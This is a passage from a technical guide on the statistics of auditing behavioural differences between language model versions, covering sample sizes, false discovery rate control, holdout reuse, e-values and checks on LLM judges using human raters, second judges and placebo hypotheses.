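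Asking the judge to score the same response again adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item gave only as much information as between one and two independent ratings, because a judge mostly repeats its mistakes.

### How many judgments a test needs

If N independent judgments are split equally between the versions, both sample sizes in the formula for the standard error are N/2, and it simplifies to

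SE = √((N + 1) / (3N²)) ≈ 1/√(3N).

For a p-value below 0.05, the measured AUC must be at least z = 1.645 standard errors above 0.5. With 100 judgments, the company needs a measured AUC of about 0.595 if it tests only one hypothesis. If it divides 0.05 by 60 to allow for all 60 hypotheses, z rises to 3.14 and the required AUC rises to about 0.682, though less strict corrections exist.

A hypothesis whose true AUC is exactly 0.595 would pass only half the time, because the measured value is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. For a power of 80%, the true AUC has to lie another 0.842 standard errors higher, which is the z for the power. If Δ is the gap between the true AUC and 0.5, then

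N ≥ (z for the level + z for the power)² / (3Δ²).

For a gap of 0.12, Pope and colleagues calculate that a test needs 144 judgments at a level of 0.05, and 412 at a level of 0.00037, which is roughly 0.05 divided by their 135 hypotheses about personality prompts. The same formula gives these numbers for the running example:

| True AUC | Judgments needed at level 0.05 | Judgments needed at level 0.05/60 |
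|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 825 | 2,119 |
| 0.60 | 207 | 530 |
| 0.65 | 92 | 236 |
| 0.70 | 52 | 133 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many judgments. With one judgment for each of its 100 held-out prompts, the company has an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.64 in a single test, or 0.73 at the stricter level. It would miss many real but modest differences. Pope and colleagues used 80 judgments per hypothesis for personas they had planted, and 400 for the faint effects of making a model forget Harry Potter.

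Testing fewer hypotheses with more data for each is often better. Sixty hypotheses with 100 judgments each require 6,000 judgments, as do 15 hypotheses with 400 each. With 15 hypotheses, a measured AUC of 0.578 is enough to pass even after dividing the significance threshold of 0.05 by 15. The company can use its discovery data to choose the 15, but it will need more held-out prompts.

The formula is only a rough guide because it uses the standard error for the case of no effect, although the calculation assumes one. Happ, Bathke and Brunner (2018) warn in *Optimal Sample Size Planning for the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-Test* that the standard errors with and without an effect can differ greatly, which leaves a study with too little data or more than it needs. They start from existing scores for one group, alter a copy to show the smallest effect that would matter, and calculate the sample size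 from the two sets. The company could do this with the old version's scores on discovery data, for example by turning one in ten answers without a warning into answers with one.

### Rare behaviours

Random held-out prompts may contain too few cases of a rare behaviour. The financially trained Qwen model that Kempf and colleagues studied gave harmful advice on only 3.4% of prompts. If the original model never does so, the AUC is at most about 0.517, because the two models' responses are alike in all other cases. A test would need about 7,100 judgments, according to the planning formula.

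The choice of measure can reduce this number considerably. The formula assumes no ties, so it fits a judge that gives harmless responses scattered scores, say between 0 and 10, which make the few harmful ones hard to detect. If the judge answers only yes or no, about 400 judgments are enough with an exact test. Side-by-side verdicts also work well. Kempf and colleagues had about 17 verdicts other than "neither", and all of them pointed to the retrained model. If each verdict were equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be 1 in 131,072.

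Comparisons are harder when both models show the behaviour. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in its rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model at a one-sided significance level of 0.05. Finding no cases does not rule out a low rate. With no cases in 100 independent prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is 3%, and with none in 520 it is 0.57%.

If the behaviour depends on the topic, the company can collect more prompts of the relevant kind. Kempf and colleagues also examined a model that had learned in training to assume its user is a woman. Neither of their methods found this, because few of the WildChat prompts could reveal it. The company has to choose the prompts by their content, not by the held-out responses, and the result applies only to prompts of that kind.

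If the behaviour appears at random, sampling each prompt repeatedly will reveal more of the prompts that can trigger it. A response that occurs 1% of the time has a 5% chance of appearing in five samples and a 78% chance in 150. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave a small Qwen model 5,694 prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers. Going from 5 to 150 responses per prompt raised the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer from 771 to 1,554, while the overall share of unsafe answers stayed at 7.5%. Repeated sampling therefore helps test a hypothesis about which prompts can trigger a behaviour, but new prompts are better for testing how common it is. With a correlation between responses to the same prompt (ρ) of 0.171, even unlimited responses to one prompt give less information about the overall rate than one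 response to each of six independent prompts.

A company can also direct the extra sampling to the prompts most likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the first five responses to predict which prompts were likely to fail, then ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth contained 25% of the failures that deeper sampling later revealed, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. A company that does this should collect fresh responses from both versions for the test. It should not report the failure rate on these prompts as the overall rate, since it chose them for being likely to fail.

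Either way, the company has to decide in advance whether it is counting prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response that counted as harmful. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can estimate that the rate per prompt is between 0.33% and 3.09%, but they cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

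## Testing many hypotheses and revising them

The company now has 60 frozen hypotheses and a p-value for each from held-out data. Suppose the six smallest are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0030, 0.0062 and 0.011. All six are below 0.05, but even if all 60 hypotheses were false, about three p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance. The number of these six hypotheses the company should accept depends on the kind of mistake it wants to limit.

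### The false discovery rate

Let R be the number of hypotheses the company accepts and F the number of those that are false. Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of even one false finding (F ≥ 1) at or below 5%. The false discovery rate concerns the share of errors instead:

FDR = E[F / max(R, 1)],

where E is the average over many repetitions of the whole study, and max(R, 1) makes the share zero when the company accepts nothing.

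If all 60 hypotheses are false, the two measures are equal, because any acceptance makes the share of errors 100%. They differ when many hypotheses are true. A company that accepts 40 hypotheses, two of them false, has an error share of only 5%, but it has still accepted a false hypothesis, which the Bonferroni correction is meant to prevent. That is tolerable if engineers will look into each finding anyway, but less so if a single false finding could do harm, for example as a claim in a published safety report.

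Testing every hypothesis at 0.05 controls neither measure. In *SAFFRON*, Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2018) imagine a company that runs 1,000 tests in a week at that threshold and makes 80 discoveries, 50 of them false.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

In 1995, the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) and gave a procedure for doing so. To apply it, the company sorts its 60 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with k × 0.05/60. It finds the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below this threshold, and accepts that hypothesis and all those ranked before it.

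| Rank k | p-value | Threshold | 60 × p-value / k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00083 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00167 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 0.00250 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.0030 | 0.00333 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.0062 | 0.00417 | 0.074 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.00500 | 0.110 |

The remaining p-values are also above their thresholds, so the company accepts four hypotheses. With Bonferroni, it would accept only the two below 0.00083. The last column shows why the procedure works. If the company accepted every hypothesis with a p-value up to 0.0030, it would expect at most 60 × 0.0030 = 0.18 false passes. That is 4.5% of the four accepted hypotheses, which is within the target. Accepting the fifth as well would raise the figure to 7.4%.

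A hypothesis can pass even if its p-value is above its threshold. If the third p-value had been 0.0028, the company would still accept the third hypothesis, because the fourth p-value is below its threshold.

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a short proof that, for independent tests with exact p-values, the FDR of this procedure is 0.05 times the share of all tested hypotheses that are false. If 45 of the 60 are false, the FDR is 3.75%.

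Pope and colleagues apply the procedure separately to each set of prompts, with a target of 0.05. The required p-value becomes less strict as more hypotheses pass. In the Harry Potter case, about ten of the 50 hypotheses on factual prompts passed, so the tenth needed a p-value of 0.01 or lower, compared with 0.001 under Bonferroni. With 400 judgments, this difference lowers the required AUC from 0.589 to 0.567. The weakest hypotheses that passed had an average AUC of 0.569, so they would have failed under Bonferroni.

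A company can abuse this flexibility by padding the list with easy hypotheses. Suppose it adds 20 obvious truths, such as "the new version writes longer answers", all with tiny p-values. There are now 80 tests, and the p-value of 0.011 moves from rank 6 to rank 26, where the threshold is 26 × 0.05/80, or 0.016. That hypothesis and the five originally ranked above it now pass, although the evidence for them hasn't changed. The FDR of the whole list is still at most 5%, but the errors will be concentrated among the hypotheses of real interest. For the same reason, the company cannot pick the three most striking findings from a long list and claim an FDR of 5% for those three.

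### Overlapping hypotheses

The 60 tests in the running example are not independent, because the ten hypotheses from one subset share the same held-out prompts and some of them mean nearly the same thing. Wang shows that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds under a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that a low p-value for one false hypothesis never makes low p-values for the others less likely. Paraphrases probably meet this condition, but opposites do not, because chance variation that favours "the new version is more formal" counts against "the new version is chattier".

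In the worst case, dependence between tests multiplies the FDR by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, where K is the number of tests. For 60 tests this factor is about 4.7, so a target of 5% could become 23%. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction divides the target by the same factor. This keeps the FDR within the original target under any dependence, but here the company would accept only the first hypothesis, one fewer than with Bonferroni. The worst case requires a contrived pattern of dependence, and the ordinary procedure is a reasonable choice for a list of mostly unrelated statements and paraphrases.

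Paraphrases also distort the count of findings. Suppose the company accepts 20 hypotheses, of which 19 are versions of one true statement and the last is false. The error share is 5%, but it rises to 50% once the company merges the duplicates, because one of the two remaining findings is false.

To find duplicates, Pope and colleagues have the judge score a shared set of responses against each accepted hypothesis, then group the hypotheses whose scores are highly correlated and keep a few representatives. They do this after testing, so the 5% guarantee applies to the longer list, not the final one. A company that wants the guarantee for its final list should merge duplicates before the test, using the judge's scores on discovery data, which also leaves fewer tests to correct for.

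### Rewording a failed hypothesis

Rewording a hypothesis that narrowly failed and retesting it on the same held-out responses can produce a false finding. Reading the responses before rewording turns them into discovery data, but even the test results alone can reveal enough about the responses to cause this problem.

Suppose the two versions are identical, and the company tests ten unrelated details on the same held-out responses, such as mentioning a doctor, using lists or ending with a question. It notes only which version scored higher on each, then combines all ten results into one long hypothesis, such as "the new version mentions doctors more, uses fewer lists, …". If the judge's score for the whole sentence is the sum of ten independent and equally variable scores, the combined difference will average about 2.5 standard errors above zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006.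 The combined difference can be significant even when none of the ten details is significant by itself.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to account for such leaks. If an analyst has learned k yes-or-no answers from the held-out data, the next hypothesis can be any of at most 2ᵏ hypotheses, and the chance that at least one of them passes by luck is at most 2ᵏ times the chance for a single hypothesis. In the example, ten answers allow up to 1,024 hypotheses, so the bound is 1,024 × 0.006, which is more than 6. Because a probability can't exceed 1, this bound doesn't rule out luck, and the result provides no evidence by this method.

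Some kinds of feedback leak much less information about the held-out data. Suppose the company learns only whether each version passed, and stops at the first pass. The proposer's tenth version then depends on the held-out data only through the nine earlier failures, so the ten versions can be treated as a list written in advance. Dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by ten is enough to correct for the repeated tests. This works only if nobody sees the p-values or the responses, and if the company sets the maximum number of attempts beforehand.

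The simplest remedy is to reserve a final set of prompts that nobody uses until the rewording is finished. The company can then use its first held-out set as freely as discovery data. It can usually collect new prompts for the final set. If it can't, and splits its 100 held-out health prompts in half instead, the smallest difference it can detect with 80% power in a single test rises from an AUC of about 0.64 to 0.70.

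Testing each revision on fresh data avoids the problem of reusing data, but each test is another chance for a false positive. Testing five versions of a false hypothesis on five fresh datasets, each at the 0.05 level, gives about a 23% chance that at least one will pass.

Dwork and colleagues also designed a "reusable holdout", which lets the analyst query the held-out data only through a program. In their Thresholdout algorithm, the analyst submits a quantity, such as the share of answers that fit a description. If its averages on the discovery and held-out data are close, the program reports only that. If they differ, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the two averages differ grows no faster than the square of that size.

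This method suits an analyst whose ideas mostly hold up. A proposer's hypotheses usually score lower on held-out data than on the examples that suggested them, and those that do would use up the limited allowance. With 100 prompts, the noise would probably also hide modest differences. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) offers an alternative that covers a wider range of hypotheses but is meant only for confirming them before publication. For most behavioural hypotheses, getting new prompts is easier than using either method.

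### Testing hypotheses as they arrive

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once. But a company that audits every new release keeps getting new hypotheses, and has to decide on each one before it sees the next. Online procedures allow this by setting each significance threshold from the results so far.

Ramdas and colleagues' SAFFRON works like a budget. The analyst starts with some "alpha-wealth", spends part of it on each test, and earns more with each discovery. Take a target of 0.05, a starting wealth of 0.025, and shares of that wealth that shrink with the square of a counter. With the recommended settings otherwise, the first hypothesis needs a p-value below 0.0076. What happens next depends on the result:

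- If it passes, the threshold for the second hypothesis doubles to 0.0152.
- If it fails with a p-value of 0.5 or less, the threshold stays at 0.0076.
- If its p-value is above 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.0019.

SAFFRON uses the cutoff at 0.5 to estimate how much of the budget goes to false hypotheses. Their p-values are above 0.5 half the time, while those of true hypotheses rarely are. SAFFRON deducts from the budget only when a p-value is above 0.5, and then deducts double. On average, this takes the correct amount for false hypotheses and almost nothing for true ones, so an audit with many true hypotheses can continue for longer.

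A new hypothesis may depend on earlier results, but its p-value must still be valid given those results, and the full FDR guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent. If the company rewords a hypothesis and tests it on the same responses, the p-value is no longer valid, and SAFFRON cannot correct for this. With online control, the company doesn't need to know in advance how many attempts it will make, but it still needs new data for each one.

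### E-values

E-values, a replacement for p-values, are never negative and average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One can think of an e-value as the amount someone has after betting $1 against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ending with at least $20 is no more than 1 in 20, so an e-value of 20 is significant at the 0.05 level.

The advantage is that the winnings can go into the next bet. If the company tests a hypothesis on successive batches of fresh prompts, it can multiply the e-values:

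E = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₜ.

The product of the e-values is itself an e-value, provided each new one has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given all the earlier data. The company can therefore check the result after every batch and stop whenever it likes. Doing this with an ordinary p-value would inflate the error rate.

A simple formula turns a p-value into an e-value:

E = 0.5 / √p.

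*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to test one hypothesis at a time. In its system, POPPER, one agent derives a testable implication of the hypothesis and another runs the test. The system multiplies the e-values from successive tests until the product reaches 1 divided by the chosen significance level (20 for a level of 0.05) or the budget runs out. For the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune signal, the first test gave a p-value of 1, which cut the product to 0.5. The second gave a p-value of 0.0088, which raised it to 2.67. The third gave no result, and the fourth gave a p-value of 0.00047, which brought the product to about 31 and past the threshold.

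The method assumes that if the main hypothesis is false, every implication is false too, which is hard to guarantee for behaviour. For example, someone could split "the new version is more cautious" into two implications, that it gives more warnings and that it refuses more often, but a model can give more warnings without being more cautious overall.

### Benjamini–Hochberg with e-values

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. To use the adapted procedure, called e-BH, the company sorts its K e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least K/(0.05 × k), and accepts the first k hypotheses.

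The proof starts with the acceptance rule. If the company accepts R hypotheses, each has an e-value E of at least K/(0.05 × R), so 1/R is at most 0.05 × E/K. Each false hypothesis accepted adds 1/R to the error share. The e-value of a false hypothesis has an expected value of at most 1, and at most K hypotheses are false, so the expected error share is at most 0.05. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the quantities depend on each other. The guarantee therefore holds for any mixture of paraphrases and opposites, without the factor of 4.7.

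In the running example, the flexibility costs a great deal:

| Rank k | p-value | E = 0.5/√p | Required, 1,200/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 50.0 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 25.0 | 600 |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 15.1 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.0030 | 9.1 | 300 |
| 5 | 0.0062 | 6.4 | 240 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 4.8 | 200 |

The company accepts none of the hypotheses. A hypothesis would need a p-value of about 0.00000017 to pass on its own. Wang and Ramdas allow a "boost" to the e-values when their distribution under the null hypothesis is known, but here the boost would multiply them by only about six.

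Most of this loss comes from converting p-values to e-values. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) cites a proof that every procedure that controls the FDR is e-BH with some choice of e-values, so e-BH is not inherently weak. But Wang and Ramdas caution that e-values made from p-values will typically give no more power than the ordinary BH procedure.

If every hypothesis got the same p-value again on a second batch of fresh prompts, the first two hypotheses' e-values would multiply to 2,500 and 625, and both would pass. After a third such batch, at least five would pass. If the company had fixed the number of batches in advance, pooling them all into one ordinary test would still be more powerful. E-values are worth the loss of power when the company wants to drop weak hypotheses early and use its remaining queries on promising ones.

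### How often untested findings are false

Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, who found high false discovery rates when agents judged their own findings, define behaviour discovery as a search with a limited budget: an algorithm sends at most B queries to a target model and returns a list of null hypotheses that it rejects, each standing for one discovered behaviour. They compared five ways of searching:

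- Self-report asks the target model to describe its own behaviour.
- Uniform probing spreads the queries evenly over fixed categories.
- Repeated-sample probing covers fewer categories but samples each query several times.
- Adaptive red teaming has an agent write difficult queries, each batch based on the last responses.
- An investigator agent keeps a log of every query and response, and uses it to choose new queries and write its hypotheses.

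The two text tasks were to find dishes for which Gemini 3.5 Flash writes longer recipes in French than in English, and to find topics on which GPT-4o mini answers without hedging words. Three image tasks concerned the colour of cats, the handedness of people, and whether a model can complete a symmetrical pattern.

Nobody has a list of these models' true behaviours, so the researchers estimated the false discovery rate from their replications, which used 100 fresh queries per finding. They used John Storey's method, which relies on the p-values of false findings being spread evenly between 0 and 1. About half of those p-values exceed 0.5, so doubling the number of findings above 0.5 estimates how many are false. If three of eight findings have replication p-values above 0.5, an estimated six are false, which gives a rate of 0.75.

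The researchers also counted a finding as a true discovery if its replication p-value was at most 0.05. This rule misses small real effects, and its results sometimes differ from those of Storey's method. For the investigator agent on text tasks, Storey's method gives an FDR of 0.27, while counting every failed replication as false gives 0.38. The researchers used the same pair of models for discovery and replication, so a scoring error could recur in both.

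They then ran each search again with e-BH and a target FDR of 0.1. Half the queries went on finding hypotheses and half on testing them. The arrows show the change from the untested to the tested version, with true discoveries as an average per run:

| Method | FDR, text | True discoveries, text | FDR, images | True discoveries, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.93 → 0.01 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 0.67 → 0.19 | 3.6 → 2.4 |
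| Uniform probing | 0.70 → 0.02 | 1.3 → 0.3 | 0.67 → 0.07 | 2.0 → 1.3 |
| Repeated-sample probing | 0.63 → 0.02 | 2.2 → 1.5 | 0.59 → 0.10 | 2.6 → 1.4 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.45 → 0.00 | 3.1 → 2.6 | 0.51 → 0.10 | 3.7 → 2.7 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 → 0.02 | 4.0 → 3.0 | 0.53 → 0.10 | 3.5 → 2.4 |

On average, methods that used more evidence did better on text, but results varied widely between models. On the recipe task, adaptive red teaming had a false discovery rate of 0.83 with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent and 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A method's error rate may therefore not carry over to a company's own proposer.

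Testing reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. Some of that loss comes from the strictness of e-BH, and some probably comes from having fewer queries left for the search. On image tasks, self-report still had an FDR of 0.19, above the target. A correction for multiple testing can't fix wrong p-values, and Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses did not have a valid test, for example because their wording was hard to turn into a measurement.

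### Adapting to the number of hypotheses

The e-BH threshold depends on K, the number of hypotheses tested, which is unknown in advance when an agent generates hypotheses as it goes. The safe choice is to set K to the largest number the budget allows, which is 30 for 900 queries in batches of 30. If the agent ends up testing only ten hypotheses because each took several batches, every threshold is three times as high as it would be with K = 10.

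Putting in the actual number afterwards breaks the proof. An agent could keep testing until one false hypothesis got a lucky e-value and then stop, so that K would be small exactly when a false e-value was large. Madras and colleagues designed DISCO to allow the actual number by restricting what the agent can see. It works as follows:

1. The agent picks a new hypothesis or one it has already tested.
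2. It sends a batch of fresh queries and calculates a p-value.
3. It converts the p-value and multiplies the result into the hypothesis's running e-value.
4. It freezes the hypothesis if the running e-value reaches 50, or after three batches.
5. When the budget runs out, it applies e-BH with the number of hypotheses it actually tested.

When the agent chooses what to test next, it sees only whether each e-value is below 0.99, from 0.99 to 50, or above 50. It drops hypotheses in the lowest range and never sees the target model's responses. The e-value of a false hypothesis can therefore affect K only through the range it falls in, and a simulation can calculate the size of that effect.

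DISCO rests on four assumptions: the freezing rules and the ranges are fixed in advance, the agent's choices depend on results only through the ranges, the distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis is known, and each response depends only on its own query. The last holds for a fixed model without memory. The guarantee is then

FDR ≤ α × A + M × P,

where α is the target, A is the average final e-value of a false hypothesis that never reaches the upper limit, M is the largest possible number of hypotheses, and P is the chance that a false hypothesis reaches the limit. With a limit of 200, three batches, a target of 0.05 and M = 30, A is about 1 and P is 0.00006, so the bound is 0.052. A low limit can be costly: with a limit of 50 and a conversion formula that bets more aggressively, the bound is 0.12.

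The experiments used a version of the guarantee that is calculated after each run. It holds unless a false hypothesis reaches the limit, which has a probability of about 3% on average. With a target of 0.1, DISCO's measured FDR was 0.01 on image tasks and below 0.01 on text tasks. It made 6.9 true discoveries per run on image tasks and 7.1 on text tasks, compared with 4.1 and 4.4 for a similar search that fixed the maximum in advance. DISCO also beat the untested methods on average, although its prompts pushed the agent harder towards testable hypotheses, which may explain part of the gap. On the symmetry task, it made about one true discovery per run, compared with 2.3 for the untested investigator agent.

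Hiding the responses from the agent did not seem to reduce the number of true discoveries. In half of the runs, the agent could see the responses and exact e-values, which can weaken the guarantee. On text tasks, those runs averaged 5.3 true discoveries, compared with 8.9 when the agent saw only the three ranges.

DISCO does not solve the problem of rewording, because a reworded hypothesis has to enter as a new one, with a running e-value of 1 and fresh queries. Madras and colleagues leave open whether a method could let an agent modify hypotheses or reuse data without losing the guarantee. They also did not test whether the replicated findings would hold for prompts from another source.

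A much simpler rule, which reports a hypothesis as soon as its running e-value reaches 10, did about as well in these experiments. It limits the chance of reporting any given false hypothesis to 10%, without correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Its FDR was 0.01 on both kinds of task, with 7.9 true discoveries on text and 5.9 on images. But in a simulation with very few real behaviours to find, its FDR exceeded the target.

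The difference probably comes from how many of the proposed hypotheses are true. Suppose a company tests 100 hypotheses with a 5% chance of a false pass and 80% power. If 50 are true, it should accept about 40 true ones and 2.5 false ones, so about 6% of the accepted hypotheses are false. If only two are true, it should accept about 1.6 true ones and 4.9 false ones, so about 75% are false. The simple rule is therefore reasonable when most of the proposed hypotheses are true, but a company rarely knows whether they are before testing them.

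## Checking the judge and the procedure on cases with known answers

A significance test can show that the judge's scores for two versions differ by more than chance would explain, but it doesn't check whether the scores are accurate. The difference may come from how the judge scores rather than from the behaviour in the hypothesis.

### How a judge creates or hides a finding

Suppose both versions in the running example put a warning in 30% of their health answers, so the hypothesis about warnings is false, but the new version writes longer answers. The judge detects 85% of the real warnings from either version. It also wrongly flags 10% of the old version's answers that have no warning and 20% of the new version's, because it tends to misclassify long answers as cautious. It will then report warnings in 32.5% of the old version's health answers and 39.5% of the new version's.

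In a single test at the 0.05 level, this false hypothesis has about a 27% chance of passing with 100 answers per version, 80% with 580 and 95% with 1,000. Fresh data would not correct this bias, and a larger sample makes the false finding look more certain.

Formatting can mislead a judge in the same way, for example if it scores any answer with headings and bullet points as more careful. The judge may also rely on its own guess about which model wrote a text. This is a particular risk with Pope and colleagues' scale, which has one model at each end. If the hypothesis is that Model 2 makes more factual errors, the judge could assign every clumsy answer to Model 2 without finding any errors. Hiding the models' names does not prevent this. Asking whether the text contains the behaviour is safer than asking which model it fits.

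Random errors hide findings instead of creating them. Suppose the judge gives a share r of all responses a score drawn at random from the whole set of scores. Then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − r) × (true AUC − 0.5).

If r is 0.3, a true AUC of 0.60 becomes 0.57, and the company needs about 420 judgments instead of 207 for 80% power. It matters most whether the judge makes more errors on one version than on the other, because unequal error rates can produce a difference that doesn't exist, while equal rates weaken a real one.

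### Agreement with human raters

The most direct check is to have people answer the judge's question for a sample of responses, without seeing its scores or which version wrote each response. The percentage of matching answers can be misleading. If only 10% of responses contain a warning, a judge that always answers "no" will be right 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

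It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

Pope and colleagues used kappa to check a judge that had a different task, which was to decide whether each hypothesis named a trait they had planted in a model, such as an interest in art. Two of the researchers rated 60 hypotheses, half of which the judge had accepted as a match. One agreed with the judge on 50 (a kappa of 0.67) and the other on 46 (0.53). The two researchers agreed with each other on 46 (0.55).

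Agreement was only moderate, but the judge agreed with each person about as well as the people agreed with each other. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the question itself, since it is often debatable whether a long hypothesis "names" a trait. The figures do not measure the accuracy of the separate judge that scored the responses, so they do not validate the AUCs.

Reading the judge's rejections can show where the errors come from. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe the internal features of a Llama model. A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, compared each description with a reference label from Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature descriptions. The researchers then examined 100 descriptions to which the judge had given the lowest score:

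| Main reason for the low score | Share |
|---|---|
| The reference label was wrong or vague | 43.5% |
| The new description was wrong | about 27% |
| The feature was active too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| The judge misjudged the match | 11% |

In one case, the feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The reference label called these technical terms about computation, while the description that scored zero correctly called them comparisons or contrasts. "Known answers" can be wrong more often than the judge, so a company should check them before it blames either model for a low score.

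Li and colleagues also had a person choose the better description in each of 100 pairs, or call a tie. The person's choice matched the judge's in 64 pairs and was the opposite in three. In the other 33, one of them called a tie and the other chose a description. The paper's main agreement figure, 81.25%, includes partial credit for some of these 33 pairs. Such a judge is probably good enough for ranking methods by their average score, but less so for deciding about a single description.

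If the company checks only low scores, it will not learn how often the judge gives undeserved high scores. It should sample both high and low scores, and calculate the judge's error rates separately for each version. In the example above, the judge invents warnings in 10% of one version's answers and 20% of the other's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, people would have to read about 220 answers from each version. A spot check of 50 answers will catch a judge that misunderstands the question, but probably not one that slightly favours long answers.

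### A second judge from another model family

Scoring the same responses with a second judge costs much less than human reading, and can reveal a bias peculiar to the first. Pope and colleagues mainly used a Qwen model as their judge, and repeated the tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5-nano. For each of three modified models, they tested about 200 hypotheses across three sets of prompts. The number that passed depended heavily on the judge:

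| Modified model | Qwen | Gemini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on another model's reasoning | 158 | 160 | 134 |
| Ten facts overwritten | 88 | 42 | 50 |
| Made to forget Harry Potter | 10 | 1 | 2 |

For the model with overwritten facts, this comes to an average of 29.3, 14.0 and 16.7 valid hypotheses per set of prompts. All three judges ranked the modified models in the same order by size of change, but the number of findings depends on the judge. With Gemini as the only judge, the researchers would have reported almost no side effects for the Harry Potter model.

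Random error does not fully explain the gap between Gemini and Qwen. Gemini's average AUC for the model with overwritten facts was 0.567, compared with 0.627 for Qwen, as expected if Gemini's scores were much noisier. But on the retrained model, their averages were nearly equal, at 0.677 for Gemini and 0.675 for Qwen. It seems that Gemini's scores fail to capture something specific in the model with overwritten facts, or that Qwen's scores reflect a cue there that Gemini's do not. Qwen's extra findings are unlikely to be luck, because it scored the texts blind and the researchers corrected for multiple tests. However, the real difference it detected between the texts may not be the one in the hypothesis.

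The judges' top-scoring hypotheses also differed. On prompts from BOLD, a set of unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, Qwen's ten highest-scoring hypotheses about the model with overwritten facts included eight of the top ten from each of the other judges. On prompts about personality and values, the overlap was 14 of 27. For the Harry Potter model on BOLD prompts, it was three or four of ten. A company should be especially cautious about a faint effect that only one judge detects.

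If the company accepts a hypothesis only when both judges' tests pass, it can use the larger of the two p-values in its correction for multiple testing. This protects against a bias that only one judge has, but it reduces statistical power somewhat. Judges from different model families may well have learned similar preferences, such as for long answers, and this rule does not protect against biases they share.

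### Counting by program

A program can check some hypotheses without a judge, as Kempf and colleagues did when they counted tables with a text search. To find warnings, a program could search for phrases such as "consult a doctor" or "do not exceed". It will miss unusual wording and wrongly count sentences like "there is no need to consult a doctor", so someone should read a sample of the answers it matched and a sample of those it didn't match. The program is still useful because its mistakes have different causes from the judge's, and anyone can inspect its rule.

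Length affects counts too, because a longer answer has more room for any given phrase. The company should calculate how well word count alone separates the two versions. If word count gives an AUC of 0.66 and the judge's warning scores give 0.64, the scores may reflect little more than length.

Comparing only answers of similar length would remove this influence, but it can also remove a real effect, because a warning makes an answer longer. If the difference disappears among answers of similar length, the company still has to find out whether the extra words are the warnings. It can delete the warnings from a sample of answers by hand and compare the lengths of the remaining text.

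### Placebo hypotheses

A placebo hypothesis is a statement that should fail, and the company mixes it in with the real ones. If the judge's scores depend on the wording of the hypothesis, placebos should pass no more often than expected by chance. With 20 independent placebos and a threshold of 0.05, about one should pass, and four or more would pass less than 2% of the time. Placebos that share responses are not fully independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

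Testing the judge on an irrelevant statement, such as "the new version mentions birds more often", shows whether it gives one version higher scores whatever the question. The company should first confirm by counting that the statement is false. An obviously absurd statement is a weak test, because even a biased judge may give every response a score of zero. A better test uses a behaviour that is similar to the one in the real hypothesis but equally common in both versions, such as recommending a balanced diet.

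Shuffled placebos are real hypotheses paired with the wrong data. If they come from another subset of the same comparison, they may be true of the new data too. The hypotheses that Pope and colleagues found for their planted traits had an average AUC of 0.88 on groups of prompts other than the one they came from. Hypotheses from a comparison of two unrelated models make better placebos, though some may also happen to be true.

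A reversed placebo swaps the two models in the statement. If the original has an AUC of 0.70, the reversed version should have an AUC of about 0.30. If it has 0.42 instead, the two average 0.56 rather than 0.50, which suggests that the judge is biased towards the new version by about 0.06 regardless of the wording. Reversal would not expose the judge that scores long answers as more cautious, because that judge would give long answers low scores when asked which version warns less, so its two results would be wrong but consistent with each other.

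### Comparing a model with itself

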